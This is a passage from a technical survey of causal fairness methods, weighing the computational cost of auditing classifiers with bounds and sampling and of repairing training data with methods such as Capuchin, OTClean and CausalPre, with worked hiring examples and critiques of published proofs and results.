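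*Is Causal Reasoning Harder than Probabilistic Reasoning?* (2021) finds that causal statements are no harder to check than purely probabilistic ones. However, the languages it considers have no summation sign. Without one, summing a probability over 20 two-valued attributes means writing out about a million terms, so the input is already enormous. Dörfler, van der Zander and colleagues (2024), in *From Probability to Counterfactuals*, allow the sign and find that the difficulty can then rise with each rung of Pearl's hierarchy:

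| Statements may contain | Observation | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additions | NP | NP | NP |
| Additions and the summation sign | NP^PP | PSPACE | NEXP |
| Additions and multiplications | ∃ℝ | ∃ℝ | ∃ℝ |
| All three | succ-∃ℝ | succ-∃ℝ | succ-∃ℝ |

In each case, satisfiability is among the hardest problems in the class shown. NP^PP is NP with access to a fast subroutine for certain counting problems. PSPACE contains the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and NEXP contains those whose solutions can be checked in exponential time. ∃ℝ concerns systems of polynomial equations in real numbers, and succ-∃ℝ concerns exponentially large systems of them written in compact form. Difficulty increases along the second row only if NP^PP, PSPACE and NEXP are different classes, which researchers widely assume but have not proved.

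Counterfactuals take at most quadratically more computation with a complete model, but can be much harder to compute with no model. Most fairness audits fall in between because they have a graph and a dataset but no equations.

### Fitted equations and sampling

The usual approach is to choose a form for the equations and fit them to the data. If the unobserved term is additive, as in offer = f(experience, S) + U₂, inferring U₂ is still a subtraction even when f is a large neural network, so nearly all the computation goes into training.

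If the unobserved term enters in a more complicated way, there may be no formula to recover it. The program then needs a generative model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data, and must draw many samples of noise that are consistent with a person's record. The error shrinks slowly as samples are added. For a 43% chance of being hired, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 draws and 0.5 points with 10,000. Even 1,000 draws for each of 48,000 people requires running the equations 48 million times.

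Mahajan's *CausalFairnessInAction* describes a Python package from Amazon, presented in 2025, that tests counterfactual fairness by sampling. The package fits structural equations to a graph supplied by the user, generates data with a person's sensitive attribute at its recorded value and at an alternative value, and compares the predictions. This takes about 10 seconds per person, or about 1 second if the interventions run in parallel. Checking 48,000 people would take about five and a half days, or 13 hours with parallel interventions. A random sample of 1,000 people would take about 17 minutes in parallel and might be enough for an audit.

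Results from fitted models need checking. For a model that predicts law students' grades, the package computed that predictions were 0.978 higher on average for white students than for Black students, but that changing a student's race changed the prediction by only 0.001. The graph has no common causes of race and grades, so the individual changes should average out to roughly the group gap. The discrepancy probably comes from the fitted equations or from how the package generates its predictions, though Mahajan takes it as an example of how fairness can differ between groups and individuals.

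### Estimates for every mediator

The package also has faster procedures that compare groups using formulas instead of samples. One of them splits the gap between groups into a direct effect, an indirect effect through mediators (attributes that lie between the sensitive attribute and the outcome), and a spurious part due to confounders (common causes of both). The direct effect for women of being treated as men is

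Σ [E(Y | man, m, c) − E(Y | woman, m, c)] · P(m | woman, c) · P(c | woman),

where the sum runs over all combinations of mediator values m and confounder values c. In the hiring data, the difference in brackets is zero for every combination of department and marital status, so the formula gives a direct effect of zero.

The formula needs estimates for every combination, but six ten-valued mediators have a million combinations, most of which have no rows in a dataset of 48,000. Many of the rest will include only men or only women, which leaves half of the bracket without data. A fitted model can fill in the missing values, but they may be wrong, and there is no data to check them against. Mahajan's package can estimate the probabilities with Gaussian mixtures, which approximate a distribution by adding up several bell curves. On 50,000 rows, this reduces the running time from about 2 seconds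 to 0.3–0.5 seconds.

A more serious limitation is that the formula combines the effects of all the mediators. For the hiring data, it would give a single indirect effect of 14 points, without separating the part through department from the part through marital status. Separating them requires a model of each mediator given its causes. With 15 mediators, that means 15 models plus one for the outcome, and an error in any of them can distort the result.

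Even perfect models of this kind are sometimes not enough. Suppose gender affects education, education affects income both directly and through occupation, and only the path through occupation counts as unfair. To calculate the effect along that path for a woman, the program must use the education she would have had as a man when it computes her occupation, but her actual education when it computes her income. *PC-Fairness* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) calls an attribute that needs two values in this way a "witness". The sum then runs over pairs of values, so 16 levels of education give 256 pairs. Nobody has two levels of education at once, so no dataset records how often each pair occurs, and the data may not determine the effect.

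Mahajan's procedure for error rates avoids a related problem by requiring a classifier that uses no mediators. On the Adult dataset, this classifier predicted a low income for everyone, so there was nothing left to analyse.

### When the data fix only a range

Mahajan's formulas for groups also assume no hidden common causes. In hiring, an applicant's degree might affect both where they apply and whether the firm hires them, but the dataset of 800 applicants has no column for degree.

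Of the 400 people who applied to engineering, the firm hired 164. Another 400 applied to sales. If a hidden cause affects both department and hiring, the two groups may differ, and the firm might have hired none or all of the sales applicants had they applied to engineering. The hiring rate if everyone applied to engineering could therefore be anywhere from 20.5% to 70.5%. The same reasoning gives a range of 9.5% to 59.5% if everyone applied to sales, so the effect of applying to engineering rather than sales is between −39 and +61 points. If there were no hidden causes, it would be 20 points.

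An effect is non-identifiable when models that fit the data equally well give different values for it. Collecting more data would make the estimates of the effect's lower and upper bounds more precise but would not bring the bounds closer together.

### Response functions as unknowns

Larger graphs need a systematic way to find the endpoints. The method that Wu and colleagues apply to fairness replaces each unknown equation with a finite list of possibilities. Fixing the value of the unobserved term turns an equation into a rule that assigns an outcome to each combination of the direct causes. Such a rule is called a response function. If hiring depends only on department and an unobserved term, there are four:

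- never hired
- hired only in engineering
- hired only in sales
- always hired

In general, a variable with m values and r combinations of parent values has m possible outcomes for the first combination, m for the second, and so on, which gives m^r response functions. A two-valued variable with k two-valued parents has r = 2ᵏ:

| Parents | Combinations of parent values (r) | Response functions (2^r) |
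|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |

The middle column also gives the number of probabilities an ordinary model needs to describe how the variable depends on its parents. With five parents, 32 probabilities are enough to predict the variable, but covering every way it might respond takes 4.3 billion response functions. The number is far larger when attributes have more values. For example, a ten-valued variable with two ten-valued parents has 10¹⁰⁰ response functions.

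The unknowns in the optimisation are the shares of people with each combination of response functions. For department and hiring alone, there are 2 × 4 = 8 unknowns, because each of the four response functions can occur among applicants to either department. The data provide four constraints:

| Applied to | Outcome | Share of applicants | Response functions that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Hired | 20.5% | engineering only, always |
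| Engineering | Rejected | 29.5% | sales only, never |
| Sales | Hired | 9.5% | sales only, always |
| Sales | Rejected | 40.5% | engineering only, never |

The effect of engineering over sales is the share of "engineering only" people minus the share of "sales only" people. It ranges from −(29.5 + 9.5) = −39 percentage points, if everyone who could be "sales only" is in that group, to 20.5 + 40.5 = 61 percentage points, if everyone who could be "engineering only" is in that group.

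This is a linear program, because the effect and the constraints are all sums of unknowns with fixed coefficients. Solvers take polynomial time in the number of unknowns, but that number grows very fast. The full hiring graph has 2 × 4 × 4 × 16 = 512 unknowns if a hidden cause can affect all four attributes. If hiring had five direct causes, storing its response functions alone would take 34 gigabytes at 8 bytes each.

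Wu and colleagues show that one program of this kind covers total effects, path-specific effects and counterfactuals for particular groups of people. The user chooses which paths to include and which facts about people to condition on. If both bounds fall within a tolerance such as ±0.1, the decision is fair. If the whole range lies outside the tolerance, the decision is unfair. Otherwise, the data are inconclusive.

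The experiments show that the bounds can reveal very little. In a simulated dataset with a hidden cause affecting several of the four attributes, all four ranges were exactly 1 wide. One ran from −0.45 to 0.55, while the true effect was 0.15. Assuming only that the counterfactual rate lies between 0% and 100% gives the same ranges, so solving the program did not narrow them.

The bounds were much more useful when there was no hidden common cause and only a witness or a counterfactual condition made the effect uncertain. For one path-specific effect with a true value of 0.179, an earlier method gave a range of −0.261 to 0.266, and PC-fairness narrowed it to 0.177 to 0.184. On the Adult dataset, reduced to seven binary attributes, the bounds determined whether treatment was fair at a tolerance of 0.1 for five of eight groups, compared with four for an earlier method. Wu and colleagues give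 no running times.

### Smaller programs and narrower ranges

Many of the unknowns are unnecessary. Wu and colleagues point out that response functions are needed only for variables that make an effect uncertain, such as those directly affected by a hidden cause. Shridharan and Iyengar (2023), in *Scalable Computation of Causal Bounds*, merge combinations of response functions that can't be distinguished using the data. In one of their examples, this cut the number of unknowns from 3.0 × 10²³ to 9,200, which a solver could handle. In another, the number fell from 6.3 × 10⁵⁷ to 9.4 million, which was still too many, so they developed a faster approximate method for such cases.

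For some graphs, the bounds provably need no optimisation. Suppose a hidden cause can affect department, marital status and hiring, but not gender. If every woman had applied to engineering, the hiring rate for women would be at least 9.5%, the share who did apply there and were hired (38 out of 400), and at most 84.5%, which is 100% minus the share who applied there and were rejected. The range is 75 points wide because 75% of women applied to sales.

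A linear program may not give exact bounds when two hidden causes are independent, because their joint probability is then a product of unknowns, which is not linear. Bellot (2026), in *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds*, gives conditions under which a single linear program still produces exact bounds. An algorithm can check these conditions from the graph and the query, provided that each group of attributes connected by hidden causes has at most two such causes. As written, the PC-fairness program does not constrain hidden causes to be independent, so its bounds may be wider than necessary on some graphs.

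In one of Bellot's examples, X affects W, W affects Y, and a hidden cause acts on X and W only. The effect of X on Y is then between −8 and +12 points. If the same hidden cause might also act on Y, the range widens to between −48 and +52 points. Ruling out a hidden influence on the final decision, which may be possible when a known algorithm makes that decision, therefore helps far more than a faster solver would.

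The narrower version doesn't require response functions for Y because the program can use the ordinary probabilities of Y given W. This shortcut fails and the program is no longer linear if the query involves Y in two situations at once, such as the share of people whom a firm would hire if X were 1 and reject if X were 0. Counterfactuals for individuals often have this form because they combine what happened to a person with what would have happened otherwise.

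Assumptions about behaviour can also narrow a range. If applying to engineering never prevents anyone from being hired, there are no "sales only" people, and the range in the hiring example shrinks from between −39 and +61 to between 0 and +61. But such assumptions can contradict the data. *Efficient Computation of Counterfactual Bounds* (Zaffalon, Antonucci and colleagues, 2023) discusses a study in which 354 of 470 men and 110 of 230 women took a treatment. Suppose an expert insists that nobody would take the treatment both as a man and as a woman. Then the 75% of men who took it would not have taken it as women. If men and women have the same mix of response functions, at least 75% of women should have gone untreated, but only 52% did.

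Zaffalon and colleagues also prove that, when the distribution of the unobserved terms is unknown, calculating the effect of an intervention is NP-hard even on polytrees, which are graphs with at most one route between any two variables, ignoring the directions of the arrows. Their approximate method starts from many random guesses about the unobserved terms and improves each one until it fits the data. Each run gives one value for the effect, and the method returns the range from the smallest to the largest, which always lies inside the true range. An auditor could therefore wrongly conclude that an effect must be positive because no run produced a model in which it was negative.

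### Sampling possible models

In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (October 2025), Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim also generate many models that fit the data, but they don't require a graph in advance. They run FCI, the discovery algorithm that allows for hidden common causes, and use background knowledge to discard implausible graphs. For each remaining graph, they use Gibbs sampling, which alternates between drawing values of the hidden causes for every person, given the current model, and drawing a new model that reproduces every person's record, given those values. Each round produces a complete model from which the program can calculate any effect.

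This method gives each hidden cause a limited number of states instead of listing response functions. Rho and colleagues prove that this number is enough to represent both the data and the effect. It is one more than the number of combinations of values that the affected attributes and their direct causes can take, so four two-valued attributes need 17 states, five need 33 and six need 65. The number of states grows much more slowly than the number of response functions, but 20 two-valued attributes would still need over a million.

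In a simulation with 50,000 rows and four two-valued attributes, the 95% intervals for the direct, indirect and spurious effects all contained the true values. Rho and colleagues then applied the method to the Compas data, with every attribute reduced to two values and a risk score above 5 as the outcome. They discarded the first 2,000 rounds and kept the next 4,000. They give no running times, but 6,000 rounds on 50,000 rows would require drawing hidden values 300 million times.

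| Sensitive attribute | Effect on a high risk score | 95% interval, in points | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Spurious | 23.5 to 27.7 | 4 |
| Age | Direct | −23.5 to 0.1 | 24 |
| Sex | Indirect | −5.8 to 17.4 | 23 |
| Sex | Spurious | −12.8 to 15.2 | 28 |

For age, Rho and colleagues write that the interval for the spurious effect is 42 points wide, but the endpoints in their table are 58 points apart. They also conclude that being over 30 has a negative direct effect on the score. The evidence for this is weak, because the interval for the direct effect just includes zero, and the range for a version of that effect averaged over everyone was mostly positive (−0.4 to 9.8 points).

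The interval for race is the only one in the table that excludes zero, and computing it required no sampling. The graph that Rho and colleagues used has no directed path from race to the score, so the spurious effect is the whole gap between the groups. Four counts are enough to calculate this 25.4-point gap.

The wider intervals also depend on the sampler's initial assumptions about the hidden causes. Where several values of an effect fit the data equally well, the proportion of samples near each value reflects these assumptions, so the middle 95% of samples can leave out values that the data allow. Rho and colleagues suggest approximating the full range with the minimum and maximum of all the samples.

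Mahajan's package produced very different results for race in the Compas data. A model predicted high risk 32.6 points more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and the package attributed 15.4 points of that gap to a direct effect, 7.1 to mediators and 10.1 to confounders. The two analyses used different outcomes, different comparison groups and incompatible graphs. Mahajan's graph has an arrow from race to the outcome and no hidden causes. The graph used by Rho and colleagues includes hidden causes but omits that arrow, so the direct effect of race in their analysis is zero before any sampling begins.

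## Repairing the training data under a causal constraint

When an auditor finds a forbidden influence, one way to remove it is to change the training data so that classifiers don't learn it. Salimi, Howe and Suciu (2019) point out in *Data Management for Causal Algorithmic Fairness* that although nobody can delete an arrow from the causal process that produced the records, an organisation can edit the records until they satisfy the independence that a missing arrow would imply. The amount of computation required depends mostly on which edits the method allows.

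### The constraint

Capuchin, the repair system that Salimi and colleagues built, enforces the independence test for justifiable fairness described earlier:

Y is independent of (S, I) given A

This constraint splits the data into groups, one for each combination of admissible values, and Capuchin can repair each group separately. Within a group, each combination of sensitive and inadmissible values is a profile. The hiring data have two groups, engineering and sales, with four profiles in each. In engineering, the repair has to equalise the hiring rates of married (50%) and unmarried (30%) applicants.

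The constraint guarantees fairness, but fair data can violate it. College II, for example, is justifiably fair, but its departments admit men and women at different rates, which violates the constraint. A repair would therefore change data that were already fair.

A simpler way to get a justifiably fair classifier is to train it only on the admissible attributes. Salimi and colleagues object that this can reduce accuracy, and that an organisation that has to release the whole dataset can't do it. The second objection is stronger. If a repair is exact and keeps each department's overall hiring rate, an accurate classifier trained on the repaired data learns only that rate, which it would also learn with the other columns deleted. Repair did give much higher accuracy than deletion in their experiments on Adult, but they attribute this to enforcing the constraint only approximately.

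### A small table as a MaxSAT problem

Capuchin's most flexible method looks for the smallest number of row insertions and deletions that satisfies the constraint. Salimi and colleagues illustrate it with a table of four rows. With hiring terms in place of their letters, it looks like this:

| Row | Gender | Outcome | Department |
|---|---|---|---|
| t₁ | Man | Rejected | Engineering |
| t₂ | Man | Hired | Engineering |
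| t₃ | Woman | Rejected | Engineering |
| t₅ | Woman | Hired | Sales |

If no row occurs twice, independence within a department means that every profile in the department appears with every outcome found there. Engineering violates this because it has no row for a hired woman (t₄). Salimi and colleagues prove that a smallest repair never needs to insert a row unless it combines a profile and an outcome already present in the same department, so t₄ is the only row to consider inserting.

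Each of the five rows becomes a true-or-false variable, which is true if the repaired table contains the row. The mandatory clauses state that if two rows of a department are present, the rows that swap their outcomes must be present too:

¬t₁ ∨ ¬t₄ ∨ t₂
¬t₁ ∨ ¬t₄ ∨ t₃
¬t₂ ∨ ¬t₃ ∨ t₁
¬t₂ ∨ ¬t₃ ∨ t₄

For instance, the last clause means that if the table contains a hired man and a rejected woman, it must also contain a hired woman. The optional clauses are t₁, t₂, t₃, t₅ and ¬t₄, each with weight 1, and the original table satisfies all of them. A MaxSAT solver satisfies all the mandatory clauses and as many optional ones as possible.

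The original table violates the last mandatory clause. Any one of three changes would fix it: adding the hired woman, deleting the rejected woman, or deleting the hired man. The solver ranks them equally, although the second leaves no women in engineering and the third leaves nobody hired there.

A group with p profiles and q outcomes has p · q variables and p(p − 1) · q(q − 1) nontrivial mandatory clauses. A group with 20 profiles and 20 outcomes, such as salary bands, has 400 variables and 144,400 clauses. Four groups with 10 profiles and 10 outcomes each also have 400 variables in total, but only 32,400 clauses. Coarse groups therefore take more computation, and groups are coarse when there are few admissible attributes. This reverses the usual pattern, in which a wider table takes more computation.

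### Duplicate rows

Real datasets contain many identical rows, and how often each row appears affects whether variables are independent. Capuchin handles identical rows by numbering the copies and treating each copy's number as part of its profile. Salimi and colleagues state without proof that a smallest repair of the numbered table yields a smallest repair of the original data.

A department with six applicants shows that this is not true in general:

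| Profile | Rejected | Hired |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 |
| b | 2 | 1 |

The firm hired a third of the applicants with each profile, so outcome and profile are already independent and no repair is necessary. But after numbering, the first copy of profile a (a1) appears with both outcomes, while the second copy (a2) appears only as rejected, and the same is true for b. The numbered table therefore violates the constraint, and repairing it takes at least two changes. One repair adds a second hired row for each profile, which raises the hiring rate from 33% to 50%. Another deletes both hired rows, which lowers the rate to zero.

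More generally, every numbered profile in the repaired table must appear with the same set of outcomes. If the outcome is hired or rejected, each department ends up with a hiring rate of 0%, 50% or 100%, whatever it was before. Attaching the number to the outcome instead fixes this example but requires all profiles to be equally common. A department with twice as many men as women would then need repair even if it hired both at the same rate.

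The problem affects only the MaxSAT method and matters most where groups contain many duplicates. Salimi and colleagues found that this method did worse than their other methods on such dense data. They attribute this to the large number of clauses, but the treatment of duplicates may also have contributed.

### When repair is NP-hard

Salimi and colleagues' claim that repair is NP-hard even for a single conditional independence also has a weak proof. They derive it from the hardness of nonnegative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of numbers by a sum of simple tables. Each entry in a simple table is the product of a number for its row and a number for its column. The factorisation problem is NP-hard when the number of simple tables can grow, but independence requires only one.

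If the distance is the sum of squared differences, standard software can find the best rank-one approximation in polynomial time, using the largest singular value of the table. For the three engineering rows above, the result is 1.17 rejected men, 0.72 hired men, 0.72 rejected women and 0.45 hired women. These fractional counts can be used as weights, but they don't determine which whole rows to add or delete.

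A better argument for hardness applies when the repair can only delete whole rows and the data has no duplicates. The data can then be represented as a graph with profiles on one side, outcomes on the other, and an edge for each row. After the repair, every remaining profile must be connected to every remaining outcome, so deleting the fewest rows means finding the fully connected block with the most edges. This is the maximum edge biclique problem, which Peeters proved NP-hard in 2003. The argument does not cover repairs that also insert rows.

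It also needs the number of outcomes to grow, whereas most fairness datasets have only two. In that case, a program can find the smallest repair without a solver by trying each set of outcomes that a group might end up with. For each set, it decides separately for every profile whether to complete it or delete it. In the engineering example:

| Outcomes in the repaired group | Cheapest way to get there | Changes |
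|---|---|---|
| None | Delete all three rows | 3 |
| Rejected only | Delete the hired man | 1 |
| Hired only | Delete both rejected rows | 2 |
| Both | Add a hired woman or delete the rejected one | 1 |

With q outcomes there are 2^q sets to try, which is four for a yes-or-no label and about a million for 20 salary bands.

Duplicates do not make the two-outcome case NP-hard either. With two outcomes, independence means that every profile has the same ratio of hired to rejected rows, u : v in lowest terms. Deleting all n rows of a group takes n changes, so the smallest repair makes at most n changes and leaves at most 2n rows. A program therefore only needs to try ratios with u + v ≤ 2n. For each ratio, it picks the multiple closest to each profile's counts. A group of 1,000 rows has about 1.2 million ratios to try, which is slow for such a small table but still polynomial.

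If the repair can only change labels, the problem is easier still. In engineering, the repair that changes the fewest labels raises the hiring rate of unmarried applicants to 50%, which takes 36 changes. In sales, it lowers the rate of married applicants to 10%, which takes another 36. The full repair therefore changes 72 of the 800 labels. So for the usual hired-or-rejected label, NP-hardness is not the main obstacle to an exact repair, although encoding the problem as MaxSAT can still make it slow to solve.

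### Independent coupling as weights

Capuchin's cheapest method, independent coupling, replaces the distribution in each group with the product of its totals:

P′(y, s, i, a) = P(y, a) · P(s, i, a) / P(a)

Dividing this by the original distribution gives a weight for each row:

w = P(y | a) / P(y | s, i, a)

The numerator is the label's frequency in the whole group, and the denominator is its frequency for that profile. If there are no admissible or inadmissible attributes, the ratio becomes P(y) / P(y | s), the Kamiran–Calders weight. Independent coupling therefore applies ordinary reweighting within each group, using profiles instead of the sensitive attribute alone.

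On the College I data, the Kamiran–Calders weights are all 1, but this formula detects the discrimination. Department A admitted 80% of men and 20% of women, or 32% of all applicants. Admitted men get a weight of 0.32 / 0.8 = 0.4, and admitted women get a weight of 0.32 / 0.2 = 1.6. After weighting, the department's admission rate is 32% for both men and women.

In the hiring data, the weights make the rate 41% for everyone in engineering and 19% for everyone in sales. A classifier that learns these rates makes the same decisions as one trained only on department.

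The running time grows in proportion to the number of rows, as with the Kamiran–Calders weights. A program needs to store only the cells that occur in the data, at most one per row. Among the distributions that satisfy the constraint, the product of the totals provably has the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original data, so no search is necessary.

Independent coupling also preserves each profile's frequency within its group. Salimi and colleagues prove that a fairness guarantee on the repaired data carries over to new data if these frequencies are the same in both. Their other methods preserve the frequencies only approximately, so they give slightly weaker guarantees on new data.

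Empty cells are the main weakness of the weighted version. Suppose a department hired 10 of 20 male applicants and none of five female applicants. Its overall hiring rate is 40%, so the repaired data should contain two hired women. But the data has no rows for hired women to give more weight to, so the women's weighted hiring rate stays at zero, and weighting fails completely where discrimination is most extreme. The alternative is to insert invented rows for hired women, but then someone must decide what to put in any further columns.

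Wide tables raise a similar problem. If a combination of admissible values occurs only once, its row gets a weight of 1, since a single row cannot show any dependence. With enough admissible attributes, nearly every combination occurs only once, so the method changes almost nothing. A classifier that generalises across similar combinations can still learn the discrimination.

### Capuchin's running times

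Salimi and colleagues timed four versions of Capuchin. "Soft" MaxSAT gives the solver only a small share of the mandatory clauses, so it enforces the constraint only partly. The binned datasets have fewer attributes and coarser values.

| Dataset | Rows | Attributes | Independent coupling | Matrix factorisation | MaxSAT | Soft MaxSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,000 | 10 | 12 s | 20 s | 40 s | 30 s |
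| Binned Adult | 48,000 | 4 | 2 s | 3 s | 20 s | – |
| Compas | 7,000 | 7 | 2 s | 3 s | 7 s | 8 s |
| Binned Compas | 7,000 | 5 | 2 s | 3 s | 9 s | – |

MaxSAT took about three times as long as independent coupling on the ten-attribute Adult data, but ten times as long on the four-attribute version. On Compas, reducing the number of attributes made MaxSAT slower. Both results fit the formula for the number of clauses.

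Because the groups are independent, Capuchin can repair them in parallel, and Salimi and colleagues did so on a cluster of 128 cores. Splitting the data into chunks made MaxSAT faster even on a single core, since solvers are much more efficient on small inputs. But parallel processing doesn't help with one very large group.

Soft MaxSAT removed almost half of the discrimination on Adult and lowered accuracy by only one percentage point. The measure was the ratio of observational discrimination, which compares the odds of a favourable decision between the sensitive groups among people with the same admissible attributes. On Compas, independent coupling and matrix factorisation did better than MaxSAT, even though MaxSAT was the slowest method.

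### Quadratic programs for path effects

Capuchin's constraint rules out every influence that bypasses the admissible attributes. Someone with a causal graph may prefer to limit the effect along particular paths. Zhang, Wu and Wu published a repair method for this in 2017 that keeps the distribution of the other attributes fixed and changes only the probabilities of the label given its direct causes. It chooses these probabilities to minimize the sum of squared differences between the old and new joint distributions, while keeping each path-specific effect below a threshold.

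In the hiring data, the unknowns are the four hiring rates for each combination of department and marital status. The effect through marital status is 4 percentage points for women. Suppose the only constraint is that this effect be at most 1 point. Solving the program gives these rates:

| Department | Marital status | Original rate | Repaired rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Married | 50% | 47.9% |
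| Engineering | Unmarried | 30% | 33.9% |
| Sales | Married | 30% | 18.2% |
| Sales | Unmarried | 10% | 16.2% |

The advantage of being married shrinks from 20 points to 2 in sales, but only to 14 in engineering. The constraint applies to the average effect among women, and only a quarter of them applied to engineering, so changing the rates there does less to reduce the average. A second constraint, on the corresponding effect for men, would reduce the imbalance between sales and engineering because most men applied to engineering.

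The repair is a convex quadratic program, which solvers can handle in polynomial time. Each path effect is a weighted sum of the unknown hiring rates, because everything else in its formula stays fixed. The number of unknowns can still be large. For example, five direct causes with ten values each give 100,000 hiring rates. Before the repair, the method also needs a causal graph, which takes computation to discover, and path effects that can be identified from the data.

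### Moving records by optimal transport

Counting inserted and deleted rows treats all changes as equally serious. *OTClean* (Pirhadi, Moslemi and colleagues, 2024) instead lets the user set a penalty for turning one record into another, so that changing someone's age by one year can carry a smaller penalty than changing it by thirty. The method looks for a transport plan, which specifies what share of the records of each type to turn into each other type. It seeks the plan with the lowest total penalty among those that make the data satisfy the independence constraint.

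For example, in a dataset of one married woman, one unmarried woman and two married men, changing one of the men to unmarried makes marital status independent of gender. A fixed rule cannot do this, because the two men's records are identical and the rule would change both. A transport plan can change half of such records and leave the rest alone.

Finding the best plan is much harder than solving the program for path effects. The independence constraint is

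Q(x, z) · Q(y, z) = Q(x, y, z) · Q(z),

where Q is the repaired distribution. Each of these terms is a sum of unknown shares, so the constraint multiplies unknowns by one another. The resulting program belongs to a class that is NP-hard in general. Pirhadi and colleagues do not analyse the complexity of their particular problem, so it may be easier than the class as a whole.

The plan also takes a lot of memory. Six attributes with ten values each have a million combinations, so a plan from every combination to every other has 10¹² entries. If the starting points are limited to combinations that occur in 48,000 rows of data, the plan still has up to 48 billion entries, or 384 gigabytes at 8 bytes each.

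Standard solvers for optimal transport need on the order of d³ log d steps, where d is the number of combinations. Pirhadi and colleagues avoid most of this with a faster approximate version, which alternates between two stages:

1. Hold the target distribution fixed and find a plan that leads to it. The program starts with a matrix whose entries are larger for cheaper changes, then rescales its rows and columns in turn until their totals roughly match the original and target data. This is the Sinkhorn algorithm, and each round takes about d² steps.
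2. Hold the plan fixed and replace the target with a nearby distribution that satisfies the constraint.

They prove that the alternation converges, but it may stop at a local optimum. They solve the second stage by repeated approximation, although the product of the group's marginal totals gives the exact answer for their distance measure. That step is the same calculation as independent coupling.

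For fairness, Pirhadi and colleagues enforce a different constraint, that the inadmissible attributes be independent of the sensitive one given the admissible ones. The plan changes only inadmissible attributes, such as marital status, and leaves the labels alone. But the organisation must then alter each new applicant's record in the same way before scoring it. In the example above, a married man would have an even chance of being scored as unmarried, so two identical applicants could get different decisions.

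On Adult and Compas, the resulting classifiers were at least as fair as those from Capuchin's methods and ranked people more accurately. On one of the two datasets, the classifier trained on data repaired with Capuchin's MaxSAT method ranked people no better than chance in every round of testing. This would be expected if the repair had pushed every group to a rate of 50%, but Pirhadi and colleagues do not investigate the cause.

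### Repair cost as a measure of unfairness

The size of the smallest repair can also measure how unfair a dataset is. *Measuring Database Unfairness via Dependency Quantification Under Differential Privacy* (Vologdin, Tao and Gilad, 2026) uses it to assess datasets that analysts cannot inspect directly. Differential privacy adds random noise to published results so that they reveal little about any one person. Replacing one row changes this measure by at most 2, so little noise is enough. At a common privacy setting, the average error is two rows.

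The computation is a much bigger problem. Vologdin and colleagues use Capuchin's MaxSAT encoding, which produces up to n² candidate rows from n original rows and a clause for every pair of candidates. Building the clauses therefore takes on the order of n⁴ steps before the solver starts. For 100 rows, n⁴ is 100 million. For the whole Adult dataset, it is about 6 × 10¹⁸, which would take about 180 years at a billion steps per second.

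They therefore split the data into chunks of 100 consecutive rows, repair each chunk separately and add up the results. Even so, the measure took 100 to 1,000 times as long as their other two measures, which finished in seconds on large datasets. Chunking can also create apparent unfairness, because a chunk may contain an uneven mix of people by chance even if the full dataset satisfies the constraint exactly.

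For the independence of sex and income in Adult, the average score was 4,574 rows. The dataset has about 32,650 men, of whom 30.4% have a high income, and about 16,190 women, of whom 11.0% do. Simple arithmetic on these counts gives almost the same answer as the solver: adding about 4,500 high-income women would equalise the rates, and no combination of insertions and deletions would change noticeably fewer rows. The solver therefore seems unnecessary for a yes-or-no outcome and two groups.

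### CausalPre

Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2025), in *CausalPre*, aim to repair much larger tables. Besides the sensitive, inadmissible and admissible attributes, the user lists additional attributes that the sensitive one does not influence. CausalPre then generates a new dataset from the distribution

P(all attributes except the label) · P(label | admissible and additional attributes)

The first factor is the same as in the original data, and only the second removes the forbidden influence. Neither factor requires a causal graph.

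The first factor covers too many combinations to write out in full, so CausalPre approximates it using small overlapping sets of attributes. For six attributes, one possible approximation is

P(V₁, V₂) · P(V₃, V₄ | V₁) · P(V₅, V₆ | V₄)

With ten values per attribute, the three smaller tables have 2,100 entries in total, compared with a million for the full table. Strongly related attributes should be in the same set, which Zheng and colleagues call a clique. Choosing the best sets is NP-hard, so CausalPre uses a heuristic. It starts new sets from the most weakly related attributes, adds each remaining attribute to the set it is most closely related to, and then links the sets through shared attributes.

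The published proof of NP-hardness has a gap. It translates a problem about covering elements with given triples, and wrongly assumes that any three elements whose pairs all appear in given triples also form a given triple. For example, the triples {1, 2, 4}, {2, 3, 5} and {1, 3, 6} contain every pair from {1, 2, 3}, but {1, 2, 3} is not one of them. The result is still correct, because dividing a graph into triangles is a special case of choosing the sets and is known to be NP-hard.

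Zheng and colleagues compared CausalPre with the earlier methods on a machine with 256 gigabytes of memory. They adapted some of these methods to their setting.

| Dataset | CausalPre | Capuchin, MaxSAT | Capuchin, matrix factorisation | OTClean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (32,561 rows, 13 attributes) | Finished | Finished | Finished | Out of memory |
| Census-KDD (196,130 rows, 28 attributes) | Under 2 minutes | Not finished after 8 hours | Finished | Out of memory |
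| Synthetic (60 million rows, 10 attributes) | Finished | Failed | Finished | Failed |
| Synthetic (60 million rows, 20 attributes) | Finished | Not tested | Out of memory | Not tested |

CausalPre handled 60 million rows with 70 attributes, and its time and memory use grew steadily with the number of attributes. On Census-KDD, it reduced discrimination by 59% to 77%, depending on the classifier, and lowered predictive performance by less than 0.7%.

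MaxSAT also failed on a much smaller table of six attributes and 50,000 rows, where it did not finish within five hours when two attributes were sensitive and one was inadmissible. That left two admissible attributes with about four values each, so groups would have averaged about 3,000 rows. In Salimi and colleagues' tests, the same method had repaired the ten-attribute Adult data in 40 seconds.

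Matrix factorisation may have failed at 20 attributes because of its implementation. Its memory use grew exponentially, which suggests that the program stored every possible combination of values. Independent coupling needs only the combinations that occur, at most 60 million here.

CausalPre's hardest step also looks avoidable. Its formula for the number of sets gives one set for the settings that Zheng and colleagues used on Adult and Compas. Drawing from the first factor then amounts to picking existing rows at random, so those results involved no choice of cliques. The same shortcut should work for any table, because the original rows already have the distribution that CausalPre is meant to reproduce. A program could keep every row and redraw only its label, based on how common each label is among people with similar admissible and additional attributes. With many such attributes, it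 would still have to estimate these probabilities with a model or from a subset of the attributes, but it would not need to choose cliques or regenerate the other columns.

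## Training and checking a classifier under fairness constraints

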